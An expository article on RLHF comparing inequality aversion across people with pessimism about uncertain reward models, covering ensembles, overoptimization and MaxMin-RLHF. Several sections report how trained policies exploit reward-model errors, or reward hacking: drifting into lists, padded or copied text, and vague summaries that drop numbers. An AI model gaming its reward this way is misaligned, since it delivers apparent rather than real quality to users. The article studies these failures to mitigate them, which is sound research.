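# Inequality aversion across people and pessimism about uncertain reward models

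## What are inequality aversion and pessimism about rewards?

Inequality aversion is a preference for a more equal distribution of well-being across people when the total is the same. Pessimism about rewards means valuing an option below its expected reward because that reward is uncertain. Of the two, economists and moral philosophers write mostly about inequality aversion, while decision theorists and machine learning researchers write mostly about pessimism. Both ideas apply when developers train AI systems on human preferences and must decide how to treat a response that looks good on average but might still be bad.

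*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps high school students with college admissions. A company trains the assistant on customer feedback, including whether customers want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

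Suppose the company changes the training objective, and the assistant begins to reject answers that leave the grant out, despite their high average score. The new objective may give extra weight to the students whom such answers serve badly. Or the company may have started scoring answers with several reward models, whose scores for these answers differ so much that the high average looks unreliable. A user would see the same change in both cases.

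### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a score that should predict these choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

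σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. This is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it matters a good deal when an objective applies a square root or a logarithm to the rewards.

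In the last stage, developers adjust the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses with high reward. They maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β controls how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe the typical failure, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard improves for a time and then often declines.

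Coste and colleagues' remedy is to replace the single reward model with an ensemble of five. They train all five on identical data with identical settings and vary only the random seed, which changes the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. If the five scores for a response are far apart, at least some must be wrong, and an optimizer could be exploiting the error. They therefore try scoring a response by its lowest reward in the ensemble (worst-case optimization, WCO) or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization, UWO). Both rules are pessimistic in the sense used in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which treats the reward of a response as a probability distribution and lowers its effective value where the reward model is uncertain.

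### The value table

A table can show what a single score for a response leaves out. It has a column for each person and a row for each reward hypothesis, which is a candidate account of the true rewards. A row might come from one member of an ensemble. Here are two answers the admissions assistant could give, with invented numbers.

| Answer A: leaves out the Pell Grant | High-income student | Low-income student |
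|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 9 | 1 |

| Answer B: recommends an unfamiliar scholarship | High-income student | Low-income student |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both tables average 5 and have a lowest entry of 1. In the table for A, the entries vary along each row because both hypotheses agree that one student does well and the other badly. In the table for B, they vary down each column. The two students do equally well under each hypothesis, but the hypotheses disagree about whether that outcome is good or bad. Suppose a dull third answer is worth 4 to both students under both hypotheses. Maximizing the average favors A or B over this answer, while maximizing the lowest entry favors this answer over both. Choosing the third answer does not by itself show whether the aim was to avoid variation between students or between hypotheses.

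At most one row is true, but every column is a real person who has to live with the result. Arithmetic on the cells doesn't reflect this difference, which also means that uncertainty and inequality need different remedies. More evidence about the scholarship could show that B is safe to recommend or rule it out, while more evidence about A would only confirm that it serves one student badly.

Welfare economists use the same kind of table with the rows and columns swapped. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato give each person a row and each possible state of the world a column.

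Standard RLHF keeps neither dimension. It pools everyone's comparisons and fits one number per response. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of a single truth. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators really differ, pooling ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model. Borda count is an old voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of being preferred to another response. It reflects how often people prefer a response but not how much they care, which is why the Pell Grant is left out.

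Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a smaller example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so a pooled reward model has no basis for choosing the middle option, although it is the only one that everyone values above 0. If the two groups' values are kept separate, maximizing the lower of the two values selects the middle option.

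### Combining values across people

Several rules turn a row of the table into one number. The simplest is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's well-being and is indifferent to who has it. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it by the sum

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

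where each w is one person's well-being and g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Concave means that the curve bends over, so each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before. Taking a unit from someone well off and giving it to someone worse off, without reversing their positions, then always raises the total. This is the Pigou-Dalton principle, and the utilitarian sum violates it, since the transfer leaves the sum unchanged.

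A prioritarian need not think that inequality is bad in itself, whereas an egalitarian in the philosophers' sense does, and would subtract some measure of inequality from total well-being. The distinction matters less for rankings, because the encyclopedia cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus a measure of inequality. "Inequality aversion" refers to the preference itself, whatever its justification.

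Zhong and colleagues use a family of rules, the power means, that runs from indifference to inequality through to exclusive concern for the worst off. For M parties with positive values v it is

W(α) = ((v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M)^(1/α), with α at most 1.

At α = 1, the formula gives the plain average. At α = 0, it is undefined, and the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, replaces it. As α falls towards minus infinity, only the smallest value counts, which gives the maximin or egalitarian rule of choosing the option whose worst-off party is best off. For any finite α below 1, the ranking is prioritarian.

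An example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with numbers added by Derek Parfit, shows how much depends on α. A parent can move to the suburbs, where a healthy child would have 25 and a sick child 9, or to the city, where treatment is available and the healthy child would have 20 and the sick child 10.

| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 15 | 17 | Suburb |
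| Nash (α = 0) | 14.1 | 15 | Suburb |
| Harmonic mean (α = −1) | 13.3 | 13.2 | City |
| Maximin | 10 | 9 | City |

Nash welfare is averse to inequality, but maximizing it still means moving the family to the suburb. The term "inequality-averse" therefore covers a wide range of views, and applying it to a system is not very informative without specifying how averse the system is.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix a zero point for rewards, but Nash welfare depends on one. If one option is worth 1 and 9 to two people and another is worth 4 to each, Nash welfare is 3 for the unequal option and 4 for the equal one. Adding 10 to every reward changes these figures to about 14.5 and 14, so the unequal option wins, even though both people's comparisons stay the same. Zhong and colleagues fix one constant for all parties and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy.

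Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change which response maximin picks, but adding a constant to only one person's rewards can. If we add 10 to the low-income student's rewards alone, her choices between responses stay the same, yet she is no longer the worst-off person in the table. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore don't determine who is worst off. Any method that protects the worst-off group, as the training method MaxMin-RLHF aims to, needs a further assumption that puts different people's rewards on one scale.

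### Kinds of uncertainty

Economists call a situation risky when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertain when they are not, as in a horse race. Mongin and Pivato add a third term, ambiguity, for models in which a person's beliefs are a set of probability distributions. In the value table, each row has a known probability under risk, while under ambiguity no single set of weights for the rows is clearly the right one. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. One common way to model it is to judge each option by the least favorable distribution in the set, which means that only the worst row counts if the set is wide enough.

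Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty differently. They call it epistemic when it comes from limited data or knowledge, and textbooks define it as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this definition needs a qualification. In Young's construction, labels for one kind of input are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden fact, while the label for another kind depends entirely on that fact. No amount of data of the first kind reduces the uncertainty, but a single label of the second kind removes it. Similarly, if the admissions company surveys only wealthy families, another million of their labels may not reveal what the grant is worth to a poor student, though asking some poor students might.

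Young also proves that the spread of an ensemble is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. In some training regimes the spread shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains, and in others it mostly reflects the random initial weights. So when the rows of a value table come from an ensemble, they only roughly represent the hypotheses that the evidence leaves open.

Labels can also conflict because people differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The signal is the kind of disagreement that bears on inequality, and collecting more data does not remove it.

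Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. They simulate the disagreement by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which treats all of it as error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers traced over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as response length, response complexity and ambiguous prompts. Standard reward models still favored one response about as decisively on the pairs that divided annotators as on those where they agreed.

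This is good evidence against treating disagreement as noise by default, though the researchers assigned the causes by hand on fairly small samples. It is weaker evidence of inequality, because someone who wanted a shorter answer is much less badly off than the student who never hears about the grant.

### Jensen's inequality

One mathematical fact connects concave functions with spread. If g is concave, then for any quantity that varies,

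g(average) ≥ average of g.

If g is the square root and the numbers are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and the square root of that average is about 0.71. The average of their square roots is 0.5. The difference, about 0.21, is the Jensen gap. The gap usually grows with the spread of the numbers. For example, 0.25 and 0.75 also average 0.5, but their gap is only about 0.02.

Jensen's inequality applies whether the average is over people or over possible rewards. If 0 and 1 are the well-being of two people, the gap is what a prioritarian deducts for inequality, and if they are equally likely values of one person's reward, the gap is a deduction for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward that makes the deduction for uncertainty, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over the distribution of the reward r and a smaller β means more pessimism. For equally likely rewards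 of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the pessimistic reward is 0.38, compared with a mean of 0.5. By Jensen's inequality, it never exceeds the mean.

### Which spread?

Some published objectives treat inequality across people and uncertainty separately. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI objective that is strictly concave across people, so that power does not concentrate in a few hands, but takes plain expectations over uncertain future states. Zhong and colleagues use both inequality aversion and pessimism. They combine the parties' values with a welfare function such as Nash welfare, and evaluate each policy under the least favorable rewards that the data still allow.

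Other papers blur the distinction between the two. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), on assigning policies to groups, introduces a coefficient as aversion to regret and then reinterprets the same coefficient as aversion to inequality of regret across the population. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers an action's reward when value estimates in an ensemble disagree and also when annotators' ratings do, treating either kind of disagreement as a reason to trust the reward less. Singha's annotators are synthetic, so nobody's interests are at stake. With real students, the same rule would lower the reward for information about the Pell Grant because low-income students value it much more than other students do. An inequality-averse objective would tend to favor that information for much the same reason.

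The two attitudes can conflict. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) considers a planner who knows each person's chance of harm but not whether the harms would occur together. If one person is certain to be harmed and another is certain to be safe, exactly one person suffers. Giving each of them a 50% chance of harm is more equal, but in the worst case both suffer half the time. If the loss is the square of the number harmed, the worst-case expected loss doubles, from 1 to 2. A planner who dislikes both inequality and ambiguity therefore has to choose which to accept.

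So when a training objective uses a minimum or a concave function, we still need to find out whether it penalizes spread across people or across reward models, and why.

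## How do reward-model ensembles build in pessimism, and does it work?

Coste and colleagues intended WCO and UWO to stop training from exploiting any one reward model's errors. Whether the rules work depends on where those errors come from and whether different models share them.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy finds responses that the learned reward overrates. It is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose all n responses are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner is then the response with the largest error. On average, the reward model overrates it by about 1.5 points when n is 10 and 3.2 points when n is 1,000. More sampling raises the measured reward without changing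 true quality. True quality falls if the largest errors occur on bad responses, such as long, repetitive text unlike anything the annotators judged.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response gets an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a flawed reward model. In the formula, the errors are divided by β and then exponentiated.

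A strong KL penalty therefore limits the damage, but it discourages every departure from the starting model, including improvements. Pessimism is meant to discourage only the departures whose value is uncertain. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), from the older literature on learning from a fixed set of data, describes pessimism as reducing overestimates but increasing underestimates. This is usually a good trade because optimization favors whatever the reward model overrates, while underrating a good response only means missing an opportunity.

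### Combining five scores

For an ensemble of k reward models with scores R₁ to R_k, the three rules are

- Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- WCO: min(R₁, …, R_k)
- UWO: R̄ − λ · [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (R_k − R̄)²] / k

The bracketed sum divided by k is the variance of the scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A five-member ensemble might score two responses as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Five scores | Mean | WCO | Variance | UWO (λ = 0.5) |
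|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Response B | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.24 | 5.28 |

A has the higher mean only because one model gives it a 10, and B scores higher under both WCO and UWO. If that 10 rose to 15, A's mean would rise to 7, its WCO score would stay at 4, and its UWO score would drop to −1.2. A single faulty model can raise the mean without limit, but it can't raise the minimum above the lowest score from the other models. The UWO ranking also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, A scores higher than B, by 5.56 to 5.38.

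A's UWO score of 3.8 is lower than any of the five scores it summarizes. Hahami and colleagues, who derive all three rules from a single formula, object that no weighting of the members could justify so low a value. They also calculate that a variance estimated from only five scores has a relative error of about 71%, so the penalty is a rough estimate.

WCO also has a less obvious weakness, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix a zero point for rewards. Each model in an ensemble can therefore shift all its scores on a prompt by a different constant without changing its predictions. If four of five models added 10 to all their scores on some prompt, the minimum would always come from the fifth, and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each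 comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change their order.

### The gold-model experiments

To detect overoptimization, researchers need the true reward of a very large number of responses. Asking people would be too expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed earlier work and used a large "gold" reward model instead. It had 7 billion parameters, while each reward model in the main experiments had 44 million. A language model answered 46,000 prompts twice, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained five smaller reward models on these choices. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the choices.

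The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Neither WCO nor UWO showed any overoptimization, but optimizing the mean reward did when the labels were noisy.

They then ran a harder test, training the language model itself with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

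The gains of 30% and 75% apply to all three rules, including the mean, which isn't pessimistic, so they don't measure the benefit of pessimism. In head-to-head comparisons after best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for WCO and 58.2% for UWO. Most of the benefit there seems to come from having five models rather than one. Pessimism made more difference in PPO. With the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% of comparisons against single models and UWO won 63.1%, though these figures varied by about three points depending on which single model was the opponent.

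The ensemble's variance during PPO suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on UWO. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some members overrate.

In the sample answers, a policy trained on a single reward model correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then repeatedly said it was a major hub. The UWO policy gave a shorter, less repetitive answer, but it wrongly placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 20 miles to the south.

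### Differences between seeds, not between people

The five reward models differ only by seed, so their spread reflects the seed-dependent part of the error in estimating one reward function. They give the value table five rows but only one column, because the gold model gives each response a single score.

The flipped labels stand in for human disagreement, but they don't express anyone's preferences. The response with the higher gold score still wins three comparisons out of four, so enough data would recover the gold model's ordering. A reward model that learns to disregard the flips is therefore correct, and it isn't unfair to anyone. With real annotators, the minority labels might come from the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, and disregarding those labels could be unfair to them.

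This kind of pessimism therefore does little to protect a minority. If the admissions company trained five reward models on its pooled customer feedback, all five would probably give high scores to answers that leave out the grant, since most customers prefer them. Even the lowest of the five scores would then be high, so WCO would leave the low-income student about as badly off as ordinary RLHF did.

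Conflicting labels can still widen the spread between models. In the PPO experiments, the variance started out much higher with label noise than without it. Real disagreement between annotators might have the same effect. A seed ensemble would then unintentionally lower the scores of some contested responses, much like methods designed to penalize annotator disagreement. This unintended penalty should shrink as the company collects more data, even though the disagreement remains.

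### Errors that all members share

An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google examined this using real human preferences for Reddit summaries and for an assistant's replies. A third task rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. At each of three model sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. Coste and colleagues had used the second kind, which takes less compute to build.

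The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged under optimization. On the Reddit task, the largest reward models gave an ordinary summary an average score of 0.67. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own picks at 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a separately pretrained model did the scoring. Only about a ninth disappeared when the scoring model shared the same pretraining, so models that share pretraining often overrate the same summaries.

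The ensembles helped, but making them more varied helped more than using a more pessimistic rule. Summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Taking the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the minimum did slightly worse than the mean, at 88.3% with separate pretraining, and the researchers found it inferior overall. On this task, conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models.

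Ensembles also failed to eliminate overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Using the smallest reward models on the Reddit task, the researchers reduced the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 and scored the resulting policies with a much larger reward model. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for policies trained on the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean made the final score worse, at −0.96. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so even these scores may be too high. When the researchers evaluated the policies with a general language model not trained on that data, they found more overoptimization.

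Eisenstein and colleagues found patterns in the outputs that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries, which the reward models scored for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong.

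A little algebra shows why no aggregation rule can catch such habits. Write member i's score for a response as

Rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error common to all members, and eᵢ is that member's own error. The variance of the scores depends only on the eᵢ. If all five models overrate a response by exactly 3 points, the mean is 3 points too high, the minimum is 3 points too high, and the variance is zero. UWO deducts nothing.

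Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem to the same effect for the mean. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of members roughly halves it. A large ensemble solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but it doesn't remove a bias that the models share.

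Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to optimization, which moves the policy far from the cases that separate good responses from bad ones in the training data. Ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near those cases, but the policy ends up producing responses where all the models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. The models' agreement on those responses is poor evidence that they are right.

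### Measuring the uncertainty better

Other ways of estimating uncertainty might work better than ensembles. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods under the same conditions. Two are ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Another randomly switches off parts of a single model and measures how much its rewards change. The last puts a probability distribution over the final layer of a single model. Each method gives a response a reward and a margin of error. The benchmark treats a preference between two responses as confident if their reward intervals don't overlap. Its ranking score adds credit for confident correct preferences and subtracts it for confident wrong ones.

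No method won consistently across datasets and model sizes. The underlying model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that keep the underlying model fixed did much better when that model had already been through reward training than when it was a general language model, as in most earlier studies. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

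This advice is in tension with the findings of *Helping or Herding?*. An ensemble whose members all start from one well-trained reward model may score better on a benchmark, but its members share that model's mistakes. *RewardUQ* tests preferences over a fixed set of responses and deliberately leaves out policy training, while the shared errors reported in *Helping or Herding?* became serious only once a policy had trained against the reward models. A good estimate of uncertainty on ordinary responses is useful, but it may not hold for responses that an optimizer has selected.

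### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some recent methods dispense with the ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train pessimism into a single reward model. Starting from an ordinary one, their procedure samples a batch of responses to a prompt and takes the one with the highest reward, which is the one most likely to be overrated. It then adjusts the reward model to minimize

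(reward of that response − reward of a reference response) + c · (error in predicting the annotators' choices).

The first part lowers the reward of whatever the optimizer currently favors. The second keeps the model consistent with the comparisons, and a smaller c allows more pessimism. The resulting reward model should give high scores only where the data require them.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. Another language model judged how often the trained policy's summary was better than a human's.

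| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. The pessimistic policy moved about twelve times as far from the starting model, by KL divergence, as the best policy trained on the ordinary reward, which suggests that distance alone is a poor sign of overoptimization. But its result was barely better, at 40.8% against 40.2%. On this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly beating it, and using both was worse than using either alone. The method did better on a task that involved writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3% against 95% for the best alternative.

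The resulting policy is also guaranteed in theory to do about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover adequately, assuming the reward model could represent the true reward. But the procedure can't remove a bias in the comparisons. If annotators consistently choose longer summaries for no good reason, the second part of the objective will preserve that preference.

Pessimism can also be built into the policy's objective, as in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Hahami and colleagues class this approach as a pessimistic objective based on preferences. Preference hacking occurs when a policy exploits errors in a learned model of preferences.

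A different approach is to penalize unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it has seen, and its error becomes the penalty. In principle, this can penalize a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, because the penalty doesn't depend on the members disagreeing.

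The researchers tested the penalty with best-of-n sampling on problems that have a correct answer. On grade-school mathematics, choosing answers by reward alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1%. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

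On a set of harder reasoning tasks, using the reward model lowered accuracy. Choosing responses by reward alone ended at 1.7% accuracy, and combining the reward with the penalty gave 11%. The best form of pessimism was to ignore the reward and choose the most typical response, which gave 22.1%.

Typicality works as a guide here because each problem has one right answer and the language model's usual responses are fairly sensible. It is less safe where people want different things, because a user with uncommon needs may need an unusual response. If the admissions assistant's typical answers leave out the Pell Grant, a penalty on atypical answers could lower the score of an answer that mentions it.

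## When a method protects the worst-off group, is that group worst off or only poorly measured?

Reward models that differ only by seed do little for a minority, because they all learn from the same pooled comparisons. Developers can address this more directly by fitting a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and training the policy for whichever group has the lowest estimated reward. This is a maximin rule across people, but because it relies on estimates, a low value may mean that the policy serves a group badly or only that developers have little data about that group.

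### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy π to maximize

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r_u is group u's reward and π_ref is the starting model. The algorithm repeats two steps. It finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward. If nobody has recorded which annotator belongs to which group, the method infers the groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating.

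In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews but ignored length, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and fairly short.

A larger experiment used simulated users. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 71.6% of the time and the smaller group's only 42%, worse than guessing. The MaxMin policy did better for the smaller group, but its reward models were trained on equal numbers of users from each group. Compared with a single reward model trained on the same even split, it raised that group's win rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points, on a test of 50 prompts. This experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works for a group with little data.

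Bakker and colleagues had earlier used a wider family of rules in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They predicted how much each person would like a candidate consensus statement, then combined the predictions using the power means W(α), which Zhong and colleagues call isoelastic welfare functions. Both methods apply a rule about fairness between people to a model's estimates. Chakraborty and colleagues define their objective using each group's true reward, but their algorithm can use only the learned rewards.

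### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a response is worth exactly 0 to each of two groups, and the estimates a and b of these rewards have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The lower estimate is

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

If two groups both have a true welfare of 0, and their estimates a and b have independent standard normal errors, the lower estimate is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. The first term averages 0 and |a − b| averages about 1.13, so the expected minimum is about −0.56. With ten such groups, it is about −1.54. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest one is too low on average because it belongs to the group with the most negative error. Best-of-n sampling selects the highest estimate, which is too high on average for the same reason.

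This bias makes maximin avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain. Suppose a familiar response is worth −0.3 to both groups and the developers know this exactly. Both groups would be better off with the response worth 0, yet maximin on the estimates chooses the familiar one about 62% of the time. Neither response involves inequality, so this choice comes entirely from pessimism about uncertain rewards.

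That pessimism can be useful. Among 1,000 equally good responses, scoring each by the lower of two groups' estimates reduces the overrating of the top-scoring response from about 3.2 points to about 2, because a response now wins only if both groups overrate it. If the groups' errors are independent, maximin across two groups has the same effect as WCO with two reward models.

Unequal noise also affects which group appears worst off. If ten groups are equally well off, but the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 for one group and 0.1 for the other nine, the poorly measured group has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time. With equal noise, it would be 10%. The poorly measured group has the highest estimate just as often, but maximin uses only the lowest.

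### Groups with little data

Small groups tend to be poorly measured. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses a known bound on the error in a group's estimated reward parameters. Apart from a small regularization term, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from that group. If one group supplies 1% of the comparisons and another supplies 99%, the smaller group's bound is about ten times as large.

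They also repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it, and the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. So even if the algorithm correctly identifies the minority as worst off, it may not help them much, because PPO then maximizes the output of a reward model trained on very few comparisons, which may not reflect what the minority wants.

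Mukherjee and colleagues solve this by letting the groups share part of the reward model. All the comparisons help train a common set of features, and each group weights those features separately. Their error bound then depends on the size of the whole dataset. They tested this on film reviews and grade-school mathematics, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score under a maximin policy.

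| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the researchers trained the maximin policy on the true rewards, the minority scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The fairness rule was the same in every case, so any shortfall from these scores comes from poor reward estimates. With a 1% minority, sharing features recovered a little under half the shortfall on reviews. On mathematics, it helped small minorities but slightly hurt those with 15% or 20% of the data, perhaps because the majority's preferences influenced the shared features too much. The mathematics results are also erratic, since separate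 models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one.

### Does high entropy identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma about which group a maximin policy treats as worst off. They consider the policy that would be ideal for each group if no other group mattered, which weights the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β). According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over possible responses.

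If this were true, developers could find the worst-off group without comparing reward levels between groups, but a small example shows that it isn't true in general. In the example, there are two responses, equally likely under the starting model, and β is 1. Group P values them at 2 and 0, while group Q values both at 3. P's ideal policy chooses the first response 88% of the time. Q's chooses each half the time, so it has higher entropy. Yet P has the lower reward under every policy, because it never gets more than 2 and Q always gets 3.

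Subtracting 3 from both of Q's rewards doesn't change Q's choices or entropy, but it gives Q the lowest reward under nearly every policy. The maximin policy then chooses P's preferred response 50% of the time instead of 88%, which leaves P worse off. It stays at the reference policy's 50% because Q is indifferent between the responses, so any change would incur a KL penalty without raising Q's reward.

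The lemma's proof omits a term that differs between groups, and the added constant shows up in that term. The proof also replaces an average over the policy's responses with an average over the group's own ideal responses. Even if we correct for the constant, a policy that splits its choices evenly serves P worse than Q, because P has a strong preference and Q has none.

High entropy shows that a group's estimated rewards differ little between responses, relative to β. The group may have mild preferences, or its labels may be unreliable. Suppose a group's reward is 2 higher for one response than for another, so it should choose the higher-reward response 88% of the time. If a random quarter of its labels are flipped, the recorded rate drops to 69%, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model gives a difference of only 0.8. The group's preferences would look milder and its entropy would be higher, even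 though its actual preferences are as strong as before.

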